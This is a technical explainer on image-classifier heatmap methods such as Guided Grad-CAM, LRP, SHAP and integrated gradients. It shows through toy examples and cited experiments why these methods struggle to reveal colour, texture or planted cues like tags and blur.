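Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged Grad-CAM map × guided backpropagation map

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it. In a test with 90 combinations of picture and category, 43 online workers identified the category being explained in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

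Guided Grad-CAM can also show some textures. Its map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes clearly enough for a viewer to recognise them, which a 14 by 14 grid can't do. But this works only for patterns coarse enough to see, and visible stripes don't prove that the network used them. Guided backpropagation draws sharp detail for almost any class, so the stripes might appear only because they stand out in the photograph.

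Guided Grad-CAM is worse at showing colour. The guided backpropagation map has one value per colour channel, and software often displays the three values as a tinted picture. The tints come from the modified gradient, not the object's colours, so an orange tint isn't evidence for orange. If the software merges the channels instead, the colour information is lost. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map can't show which detectors contributed, because Grad-CAM has already added its feature maps together.

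Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of each picture, measured how the classifier's score changed, and compared these changes with the maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two. Even the highest of these correlations is weak.

### LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share, known as its relevance, from the units it feeds into, and divides that relevance among its own inputs. The central principle is conservation, which means that the total stays the same in every layer:

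f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σ (relevance of all pixels)

In this equation, j runs over the units of one layer and i over the units of the layer before it. Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone doesn't determine a heatmap, because many ways of dividing the score satisfy it. LRP therefore needs a rule for each layer.

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network processed the picture. That contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, the input's value times the weight of the connection. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum it joins:

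Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (ε + Σₕ zₕⱼ)] Rⱼ

Adding ε keeps the shares from becoming enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out, but some relevance then disappears at each step, so conservation is only approximate. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses ε = 0.001.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately:

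Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁻] Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total constant. Two common settings are α = 1 with β = 0, which ignores negative contributions, and α = 2 with β = 1. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the second setting produces sharp, "nice-looking" heatmaps.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose a small layer has one output unit with three inputs. An orange-colour detector has value 3 and weight 3, a round-edge detector has value 3 and weight 1, and a blue-colour detector has value 2 and weight −2. Their contributions are 9, 3 and −4, which add up to 8, and the output unit's relevance is also 8. The example uses ε = 2, far larger than usual, to make the effect of ε visible.

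| Input | Basic rule | Epsilon rule, ε = 2 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange colour | 9 | 7.2 | 6 | 12 |
| Round edge | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Blue colour | −4 | −3.2 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 8 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |

All four columns describe the same network and picture, but the blue detector is treated as irrelevant with α = 1 and as strong evidence against the class with α = 2. A reader who sees no negative areas in an LRP heatmap therefore needs to know which rule produced it before concluding that nothing counted against the label.

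In practice, people use different LRP rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for layers near the output and a rule that favours positive contributions for the convolutional layers, because the basic rule gives noisy maps in deep networks. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found no clear difference in faithfulness on VGG-16 between a rule that follows only positive contributions and one that also subtracts negative ones. Such tests may therefore not show which rule better accounts for negative evidence.

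Unlike Grad-CAM, LRP keeps the detectors apart for most of the calculation. In the example, the orange detector and the round-edge detector each have their own relevance. But every unit adds up the relevance it receives from all the units above it, so by the time relevance reaches a pixel, the shares that came through the orange detector and the round-edge detector have mixed. Achtibat and colleagues undid this mixing by following one detector at a time.

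The last merger takes place at the pixel. LRP assigns relevance to the red, green and blue values separately, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes how these are then pooled into one value per pixel. The pooling hides some interesting differences between rules. Take a bright orange pixel with a red value of 1 and a blue value of 0, and a filter with a weight of +2 on red, −2 on blue and 0 on green. The basic rule gives all the relevance to red, because multiplying the blue weight by zero leaves nothing. A special rule for the pixel layer, the zᴮ rule, takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have:

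share of input i ∝ xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻

With a lowest value l of 0 and a highest value h of 1, red and blue each get a share of 2, so half of the relevance now goes to the blue channel because blue is absent. This describes an orange detector better, but both rules give the pixel the same total once the software adds the channels together.

Readers then have to infer the property from where heat appears. Bach and colleagues did this with an older type of classifier that counts small visual patterns. They concluded from several heatmaps that blue sky seemed to help the classifier recognise aeroplanes, and that certain fur textures seemed to matter for cats. One clue that fur texture mattered was that wood and plaster similar to a cat's fur in texture and colour also received heat. The inference is sensible, but it relied on several pictures and a chance mistake by the classifier, and it doesn't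 separate texture from colour.

LRP also has trouble separating classes. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, found that its maps for "zebra" also marked other objects and parts of the background. They explain this with a small network in which one input contributes strongly to two classes. Standard LRP gives that input the most relevance for either class, even though it doesn't help tell them apart. Colour is often such an input, since a detector for the colour orange might support "orange" and "basketball" equally. Iwana and colleagues fix this by subtracting the relevance of competing classes, but their method did badly on some photographs in which the object filled the picture.

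### SHAP

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, takes its rule for dividing a score from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to split the winnings of a team among its players. In an image classifier, the players are pixels or patches, and the winnings v(S) are the class score when only the set S of players is visible. Player i receives:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

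The second bracket is the change in score when player i joins the set S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum an average over all possible orders in which the n players could appear. As Cai explains, this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once:

- A player that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Two players that always have the same effect get the same share.
- The shares add up to v(all players) − v(no players), which is completeness.
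- If the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for those scores.

Under the second condition, SHAP must give the patches of an orange's peel equal shares if they are interchangeable, so the heat for a global cue spreads evenly over the fruit.

Spreading the credit fairly among the patches hides how they worked together. Suppose two classifiers each score a picture of an orange 1 when its left and right halves are both hidden and 9 when both are visible. One relies on colour, so either half alone is almost enough for a score of 9. The other relies on the complete round outline, so one half is useless without the other.

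| Visible part | Score of the colour classifier | Score of the outline classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Left half only | 8 | 1 |
| Right half only | 8 | 1 |
| Both halves | 9 | 9 |

In the colour classifier, the left half adds 7 points if it appears first and 1 point if it appears second, an average of 4. In the outline classifier, it adds 0 or 8 points, also an average of 4. The right half averages 4 in both classifiers too. The two heatmaps are therefore identical, although one classifier used a colour and the other a shape. The scores in the table differ between the classifiers, but averaging removes the difference.

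SHAP also needs a definition of "hidden". A network can't process a picture with a hole in it, so the software fills the hole from a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several options, including a fixed value such as zero, the average of the data, a blurred copy of the picture and samples from the training set. A more demanding option is to average over realistic ways to fill the hole, given what is still visible. This gives the same shares as using unrelated samples only when the players are statistically independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph never are. The baseline also determines whether a colour can receive any credit, because a patch that matches its replacement adds nothing.

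Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for images. The formula requires a score for every set of visible players, and n players have 2ⁿ sets. Twenty patches need about a million scores, and a 14 by 14 grid needs roughly 10⁵⁹. Image software therefore approximates the values in two main ways.

Kernel SHAP tries a sample of sets and fits a weighted sum to the scores, much like LIME. The difference is in how much each set counts in the fit. For a set with s of the n players visible, the weight is:

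weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. With these weights, the fit would produce the exact Shapley values if it used every set, but it gives an estimate when it uses a sample. To limit the computation, people normally use a modest number of patches, which makes the map coarse.

Gradient-based versions of SHAP are faster and work at the level of pixels. GradientSHAP, for example, averages integrated gradients over several baselines. Like integrated gradients, it gives a separate value for each colour channel.

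SHAP can only assign credit to whatever is chosen as the players. Cai shows that HiResCAM approximates the Shapley value for a game in which each player is a position in the feature maps, with all the detectors at that position grouped together. The result can therefore only describe the importance of positions. The Shapley formula also allows colour channels or detectors to be the players.

### The methods side by side

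These differences in design lead to different heatmaps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such explanations is correct usually makes little sense, because each method measures something slightly different.

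The table describes the standard version of each method. The entries in the last column follow from the formulas, provided the method has marked the right place.

| Method | Resolution | Sign | Channel information | Baseline | Cue it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Pixel | Lost | Lost, because only the largest of three colour values remains | None | Small details that the score is sensitive to |
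| Integrated gradients | Pixel | Kept | Colour channels kept until display | Required | Small objects and marks that differ from the baseline |
| LIME | Patch | Kept | Lost | Required, to hide patches | Objects that fill one or a few patches |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse, such as 14 by 14 | Positive only | Lost, because it adds the feature maps together | None | One compact object or part |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel, within a coarse region | Mostly positive evidence | Detectors lost, colour values hard to interpret | None | Parts with clear edges, and coarse patterns such as stripes |
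| LRP | Pixel | Depends on the rule | Kept inside the network, lost when it pools the colour channels | None chosen by the user, though the basic rule gives zero inputs no relevance | Object parts, and evidence against a class under some rules |
| SHAP | Patch or pixel | Kept | Kept only if the colour channels are players or the version uses gradients | Required | Objects, and cues that several patches share |

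## What does a heatmap look like when the cue is a colour or a texture?

The two classifiers below each have a one-line formula, so we know which cue is behind each heatmap. One depends only on colour and the other only on texture. Both are simple enough that we can calculate every heat value by hand.

### An orange disc on a grey background

The colour classifier measures how much more red than green a picture contains. For a picture with N pixels, the class score is:

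f = (1/N) Σ (R − G)

R and G are a pixel's red and green values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all pixels. Shuffling the pixels does not change the score, so the score does not depend on shape.

The test picture is an orange disc, with red, green and blue values of (1, 0.5, 0), on a grey background of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the disc covers 40% of the picture, the score is 0.2. Each orange pixel adds 0.5/N to the score, where N is the number of pixels in the picture, and the grey pixels add nothing.

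Gradient × input, integrated gradients, SHAP and the basic LRP rule all give the same attributions here when the baseline is black. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that several such methods agree whenever the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. SHAP gives the same result because each input adds the same amount to a weighted sum, whichever other inputs are visible.

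| | Red | Green | Blue | Sum of the three | Sum of absolute values | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange disc | 1/N | −0.5/N | 0 | 0.5/N | 1.5/N | 1/N |
| Grey background | 0.5/N | −0.5/N | 0 | 0 | 1/N | 1/N |

Adding the three channels gives a bright disc on a black background. This map is correct, since the whole score came from the disc. But it shows only the disc's shape, so a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier recognises round objects. Grad-CAM would produce the same disc if the network stored R − G in a feature map.

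The last two columns show how much the heatmap depends on the way software merges the channels. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a widely used method, which takes the absolute value of each attribution and then adds the three channels. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) add the channels before taking the absolute value.

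In this picture, the background lights up only if the software takes absolute values before adding. The background then gets two-thirds of the disc's heat, even though it contributed nothing to the score. If the software adds first, the +0.5 and −0.5 of a grey pixel cancel out. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which keeps only the largest of the three gradients, is flat everywhere, so it doesn't show the disc.

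### Black and white stripes

The texture classifier measures the contrast between neighbours. Its picture is a single row of N pixels with brightness x between 0 and 1, and the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first:

f = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)²

A row of uniform brightness scores 0, however bright it is, while a row that alternates between 0 and 1 scores 1, because every pixel differs from its neighbour by 1. Since the evidence is the difference between neighbouring pixels, no single pixel is evidence by itself.

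Integrated gradients with a black baseline fades the stripes in from black. When the fade is a fraction t complete, the bright pixels have the value t and the dark ones are still 0. The gradient at a bright pixel is then 4t/N, which averages 2/N over the fade. The pixel's value changes by 1, so its attribution is 2/N. A dark pixel doesn't change, so its attribution is 0 whatever its gradient is. The attributions of the N/2 bright pixels therefore add up to the entire score of 1.

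The resulting heatmap looks like one from a classifier that counts bright pixels. A white baseline reverses the map, giving dark pixels 2/N and bright ones 0. A mid-grey baseline gives every pixel 1/N, so the map is flat. SHAP gives the same values as integrated gradients for all three baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, as it usually is for a black image. That doesn't help us choose here, because black, white and grey rows all score exactly zero. The flat map is arguably the fairest of the three, since it gives both pixels in each pair equal credit for the difference between them, but it also looks the least like a texture.

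### Thin credit and bright displays

When a cue covers a large area, as the dots on the woodpecker's torso do, each pixel gets little of the credit. Suppose the disc picture had 224 by 224 pixels and also contained a 100-pixel tag, and that the tag and the disc each added 0.2 points to the score. Each tag pixel would get 0.002 points, about 200 times as much as each orange pixel, which would get about 0.00001.

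The heatmap's appearance then depends on how the software rescales the values. If it divides by the largest value, the tag has a brightness of 1 and the disc has 0.005, which is indistinguishable from black. Many programs instead cap the values at the 99th percentile, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave a map almost entirely black. The tag's 100 pixels all belong to the top 1%, so the cap falls at the disc's value, and the tag and the disc both appear at full brightness.

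The kind of rescaling that hid an orange cast in the Grad-CAM example can also magnify noise. Suppose a tint gives each pixel 0.00002 points, and small calculation errors move individual values up or down by 5%. The software then stretches the gap between 0.000019 and 0.000021 over the full scale, so the viewer sees only the errors.

Comparing several maps can also mislead. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) notes that the highest value in each map usually gets the same shade, so maps can look equally important even when their values differ drastically. It proposes using one scale for the whole set. *Visual-TCAV* found a similar effect in its own concept maps, where rescaling each picture's map separately considerably increased the apparent response in pictures without the concept. A shared scale would show that a map is faint, but not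 whether the faint heat comes from a colour.

Credit can even fall to zero if a network needs only some of the evidence. For example, a classifier might output 1 if at least 10% of a picture is orange and 0 otherwise. If an orange disc covers 40% of the picture, hiding any single pixel doesn't change the output, so a method that hides pixels one at a time produces a blank map. The plain gradient is also zero at every pixel. SHAP would still divide the output of 1 evenly among the orange pixels.

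Ancona and colleagues saw something similar with a handwritten zero. Hiding pixels one at a time was better at finding the few pixels with the largest individual effect. But after about 20 pixels had been removed, following the ranking from integrated gradients lowered the score more. They suggest that the pixels in the middle of the zero had little effect alone but a large effect together.

### Different classifiers, identical maps

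A classifier that ignores colour can produce the same bright disc as the colour classifier. Suppose it adds up the brightness, (R + G + B)/3, of the pixels inside a round window that happens to fit the disc exactly, and divides by N. Orange and grey both have a brightness of 0.5, so each pixel inside the window gets 0.5/N and every other pixel gets 0. The score is 0.2, and the summed heatmap is the same as the colour classifier's. Painting the disc grey would distinguish the two classifiers, because the colour classifier's score would fall to 0 while the window classifier's stayed at 0.2.

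The striped map can also come from a classifier that measures only brightness, with the score (2/N) Σ xᵢ. Like the contrast classifier, it gives the stripes a score of 1. With a black baseline, the heatmap for either classifier assigns 2/N to each bright pixel and 0 to each dark one. But the two classifiers score an all-white row differently, with 2 for brightness and 0 for contrast.

A second baseline would help distinguish the two classifiers in this case. With a white baseline, the dark pixels get +2/N from the contrast classifier and −2/N from the brightness classifier. But this works only if the software keeps the sign, because the absolute values are the same.

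Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result that covers every method that satisfies completeness and treats non-interacting inputs separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For any such method, infinitely many pairs of models share an attribution but respond in completely different ways when the input changes. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the input would raise the score.

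The theorem requires a family of models flexible enough to include both members of a pair, as neural networks generally are. It shows that such pairs exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that for a specific question about a model, repeatedly changing the input and recording the score can be more reliable than a complex attribution method.

Sturmfels and colleagues built an example in which the cue is global. They scattered noise over pictures of handwritten digits and made its intensity encode the correct digit. One network learned to classify these pictures with over 99% accuracy, while another had random weights and could only guess. The two networks' heatmaps looked the same. They designed the pictures to get this result, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. But it shows that a heatmap spread over the whole picture can come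 from a network that uses a global cue almost perfectly or from one that has learned nothing.

### The colour of the baseline

If the baseline for the disc picture is uniformly orange, the disc gets 0 and each background pixel gets −0.5/N. Software that displays absolute values then shows a bright background around a dark disc. The arithmetic is correct, because the map now shows why the picture scores lower than the all-orange baseline. But a viewer who doesn't know the baseline would conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

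Sturmfels and colleagues describe integrated gradients as blind to whichever colour serves as the baseline. In their photograph of a killer whale, a map with a black baseline left out the black parts of the animal. They considered several other baselines, each with its own weakness. One is the picture that differs as much as possible from the original at every pixel, but they object that it still contains a lot of information about the original. In the extreme case of the stripes, this baseline is the same stripes with black and white swapped, which also scores 1, so every attribution is zero.

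The baseline can also be a blurred copy of the image. Blurring turns fine stripes into even grey, so it removes the texture. But the middle of a large orange disc stays orange, so the baseline already contains the colour the map should explain. Heat appears only at the rim, where blurring mixes orange with grey. With an equal mixture, pixels just inside the edge get 0.25/N and those just outside get −0.25/N. A map of absolute values shows a ring, which looks like evidence that the classifier used the outline.

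Sturmfels and colleagues also tried random noise and photographs from the training set as baselines. A single noise picture will match the original at some pixels by chance, so they recommend averaging the maps from many such pictures. The table shows how these baselines affect the results for the two toy pictures, with the three channels added together. The last row uses noise from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, with values outside the allowed range moved to the nearest limit.

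| Baseline | Orange disc | Grey background | Bright stripes | Dark stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5/N | 0 | 2/N | 0 |
| White | 0.5/N | 0 | 0 | 2/N |
| Mid-grey | 0.5/N | 0 | 1/N | 1/N |
| Blurred copy | 0, with a positive rim | 0, with a negative rim | 1/N | 1/N |
| Average over many noise pictures | 0.5/N | 0 | about 0.74/N | about 0.74/N |

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 methods on three collections of photographs with two networks. This averaged noise baseline, using 16 noise pictures, came first on seven of nine measures. One measure tracks the probability of the correct class as the most highly marked pixels are removed, so a lower value is better. It fell from 0.264 with a black baseline to 0.090 with the averaged noise baseline. The corresponding measure for restoring the marked pixels, where higher is better,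 rose from 0.277 to 0.458.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also found that the choice of baseline made a large difference to integrated gradients. On 500 ImageNet pictures, a combined score for removing and restoring pixels was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

These improvements matter because a map that omits the black parts of a whale marks the wrong places. But the scores measure only whether a map marks the right places, and in the two toy pictures even the best baseline gives a silhouette for colour and a flat map for texture. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices like the baseline, so people should report those choices along with the map.

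### Apples and oranges

In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) describe a photographic counterpart to the orange disc. They trained a network to tell apples from oranges, and it classified 87.7% of test pictures correctly. They expected a good heatmap to mark the fruit's coloured surface but not its outline or the background, because both fruits are round.

Their baseline for a photograph of an apple is a generated photograph of an orange. They trained an image generator to make a realistic picture that the classifier would label as the other fruit, while staying as close to the original as possible so that, ideally, only the fruit changes.

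Shih and colleagues then compared this baseline with five others, using integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT:

- All-black and all-white baselines often produced heat in the background.
- A blurred copy mostly produced heat along the edges of the fruit, much like the ring around the toy disc.
- The most similar training photograph of the other fruit sometimes added features of its own to the map.
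- Averaging over training photographs gave noisy maps with heat in the background.
- The generated baseline marked the whole fruit, with very little heat elsewhere.

The comparison is good evidence that changing the baseline alone can change a map from "outline" to "whole fruit". It is weaker evidence that the last map is correct, because Shih and colleagues inferred from the fruits that the network should use colour but didn't test whether it did. A network can also learn that apples tend to appear among leaves, in which case heat in the background would be accurate.

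The heatmap of the whole fruit is still a silhouette. In the toy picture, a baseline with a green disc (0.5, 1, 0) gives each disc pixel 1/N and the background 0. The resulting map has the same shape as with a black baseline but is twice as bright. A generated orange may also differ from the apple in the texture of its peel, and the heatmap merges the colour and texture changes. A viewer can see that red became orange by comparing the photograph with its baseline, but not from the heatmap alone.

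Some later work uses real examples of the other class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of tissue slides by comparing patches from a tumour slide with patches from tumour-free slides. The method works on numerical summaries of the patches, where zero can have an unintended meaning, so an all-zero baseline was unsuitable. Patches from another slide are realistic, but they may also differ in ways unrelated to the tumour, as the similar training photographs of fruit did.

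### Separate maps for red, green and blue

One could object that these examples only show a flaw in how the heatmap is displayed. Software could show a separate signed map for each colour channel instead of adding the channels together. Separate maps do preserve useful information, since they distinguish the two classifiers even though their summed maps are identical. The colour classifier gives the disc +1/N for red and −0.5/N for green, while the classifier with the round window gives it +0.33/N for red and +0.17/N for green.

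Even so, the separate maps are hard to read as colours. The grey background gets +0.5/N for red and −0.5/N for green, so the red map lights up in a place with no red tint. The values also depend on the baseline, even when the baseline is colourless and the sum stays the same:

| Baseline | Red | Green | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1/N | −0.5/N | 0 | 0.5/N |
| Mid-grey | +0.5/N | 0 | 0 | 0.5/N |
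| White | 0 | +0.5/N | 0 | 0.5/N |

All three rows describe the same orange pixel and the same classifier. With a white baseline, green appears to be the evidence, although it lowers the score. Green's value is positive because orange contains less green than white does.

A deeper problem is that hue is a relation between the channels. Yellow needs both red and green. Suppose one classifier scores a pixel by the product R × G, so it responds only when both are present, and another uses the average (R + G)/2. For a yellow pixel (1, 1, 0) and a black baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP give +0.5 to red and +0.5 to green for both classifiers. But a pure red pixel scores 0 with the product and 0.5 with the average, so the separate channel maps can't show whether a classifier requires yellow or also responds to red. Ancona and colleagues explain that, in general, one number per input is too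 little to describe how inputs work together.

Finding out which colour matters requires trying other colours. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues did this in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) by painting random patches of a picture red, green, blue, white or black. They used 8,000 painted copies per picture and made one map for each paint colour. Each map shows how much the class score rises or falls, on average, when a spot has that colour instead of its original appearance.

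Painting a pixel of the toy disc red would raise the score by 0.5/N, painting it green would lower it by 1.5/N, and painting it blue, white or black would lower it by 0.5/N. The classifier would therefore respond even more strongly to red than to orange, which none of the maps above shows.

Painting over the white arrow on a traffic sign lowered the score whatever the paint's colour, which suggests that the arrow's shape mattered. Blue and green paint raised the score near the edge of the sign, so a bluish colour probably counted as evidence there. The five maps were often similar for ImageNet photographs, which Hatakeyama and colleagues take to mean that detailed texture mattered more than colour. But paint, like blacking out, hides both texture and outlines, so similar maps don't show which of the two the network used.

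The result also depends on which colours the experimenters try. When a network mistook a "priority road" sign for a "no vehicles" sign, red paint in the centre strongly raised the score for the correct label. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that the network made the mistake because the centre wasn't red, possibly due to overexposure. But the centre of a German priority road sign is yellow. Yellow was not among the five paints, so red may have been the closest substitute.

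## Do heatmaps find a colour, blur or pattern planted on purpose?

Nobody could check whether the traffic-sign network's colour maps were right, because nobody knew which colours it had learned to use. The right answer was known for the toy classifiers, but they were far simpler than a trained network. Planting a cue makes it possible to check an ordinary trained network, because its heatmaps should mark the altered area.

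But the network may not use the planted signal if the pictures contain other good evidence. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a dataset that Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim had made in 2020. Its backgrounds perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird, so its makers expected a correct heatmap to mark only the background. However, a network trained on these pictures was also highly accurate when given only the animal, so heat on the animal could have been correct.

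### Bird photographs with coin-toss labels

To solve this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species. For each experiment they took two species and gave every picture a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered only the pictures with one of the two labels. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%, so one that scores above 95% must be using it.

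They tried five alterations, which imitate accidents that can happen when people collect pictures:

- **Blur** softens everything outside a circle in the middle of the picture.
- **Brightness** darkens the centre, most strongly at the midpoint.
- **Hue** shifts the colours inside a vertical stripe.
- **Noise** replaces random pixels inside a vertical stripe with random colours.
- **Watermark** prints "IMG" and four random digits somewhere inside a rectangle.

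The effective region is the set of pixels that an alteration can change. For the watermark, this is the whole rectangle in which the text can appear. The region stays the same for unaltered pictures, since a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

The score for a heatmap is its attribution percentage, the share of all heat that falls inside the effective region F:

Attr% = (sum of |sᵢ| over pixels in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

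Here sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. A map scores 100% if all its heat is inside the region, even if the heat doesn't fill the region. A map with equal heat everywhere scores the share of the picture that the region covers, such as 40% for a region covering 40% of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested five methods on the 70 or so that passed 95% accuracy: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. The last column below shows how far each average rises above an even map's average, as a share of the largest possible rise.

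| | Region's share of the picture | Share of heat in the region | Rise above an even map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all alterations | 40% | 69% | 48% |
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% | 74% |
| SHAP, blur | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% | 36% |
| All five methods, blur | 36% | 45% | 14% |

SHAP did best of the five methods. LIME did worst, averaging 49%, probably because its patches didn't separate the altered area from the rest. Across methods, the watermark was the easiest alteration to find and blur the hardest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the watermark resembles an object, and convolutional networks tend to locate objects even without being trained to. For hue, brightness and noise, they give plots instead of averages, and the results vary widely between methods.

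Some of the shortfall may come from how the score is calculated. It counts positive and negative heat alike, so faint noise over a large area can outweigh a clear signal in a small one. The assumption that pixels outside the region can't help the network is also doubtful for some alterations. A dark centre could be a dimmed photograph or a black bird, and comparing it with the edges would help the network tell which, so a little heat outside the region might be correct. But neither problem easily explains why the same method did so much better on a watermark than on blur.

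Heatmaps might also do badly on blur because it's faint. To test whether faintness matters, Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration while keeping its region fixed, for example by using a blur of 2 to 10 pixels or a font of 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP generally put more heat in the region as the alteration became easier to see. The heat from Grad-CAM and LIME stayed roughly constant, so faintness can't be the main reason for their failures.

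In another test, they let the species become informative again by keeping each original label with a probability r between 0.5 and 1. One way to calculate how much heat the region deserves is to treat the region and the rest of the picture as two players in the Shapley game, with accuracy as the winnings. For a network that is always right, the region raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it joins first, and by at least 1 − r if it joins second. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives:

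region's share ≥ 1.5 − r

The region should get all the credit when r is 0.5 and at least 80% when r is 0.7. When r is 1, the species alone would be enough, so the minimum falls to 50%. SHAP's heat on the watermark fell clearly as r rose, but the heat on the other alterations hardly changed. This lack of change isn't necessarily a mistake at high r, because a network may still use the alteration when it doesn't need to. At r = 0.5, however, nearly all the heat should have been in the region, but it wasn't.

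### A tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background

Experimenters who plant a cue know where to look for it, but a doctor or engineer who receives a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested both situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

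To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to pictures the network had put in other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class. For a network to count as normal, fewer than 10% could switch, for all three cues and every class.

Three measures compare heatmaps with each other or with a correct map, which marks only the cue:

- **Known cue** compares a spurious network's map of a picture containing the cue with the correct map. A high score is good.
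- **Unknown cue** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for a picture without the cue. A high score is bad, because the spurious network's map gives no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for a picture with the cue. A high score is bad, because the normal network also appears to depend on the cue.

The comparison uses a standard index of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for a known cue, with the tag first and the blur second:

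| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |

The tag scored much higher than the blur in all twelve comparisons. The stripes scored similarly to the tag, from 0.59 to 0.89 on hand X-rays, so heatmaps can show at least some patterns. These stripes have sharp edges and a fixed place, so a map can mark them as it would an object. A blurred background also has a place, but it has no edges or parts of its own.

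The failure on blur is less certain than the table suggests, for two reasons. The paper's appendix lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, without explaining the difference. The index may also give higher scores to heatmaps for small cues. The correct map for a tag is dark almost everywhere, so any mostly dark heatmap will resemble it. The correct map for a blurred background is bright over a large area, so a network that uses blur in only one corner would score badly even if its heatmap were accurate. Still, Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness with a score that doesn't require heat to fill the region.

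False alarms were common. For dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps of normal networks scored 0.76 for similarity to a map that marks only the tag, while those of spurious networks scored 0.71. Heat on the tag was therefore no evidence that a network used it. The similarity score favours mostly dark maps, which may have inflated both numbers, but this can't make the spurious networks' maps more informative than the normal networks' maps.

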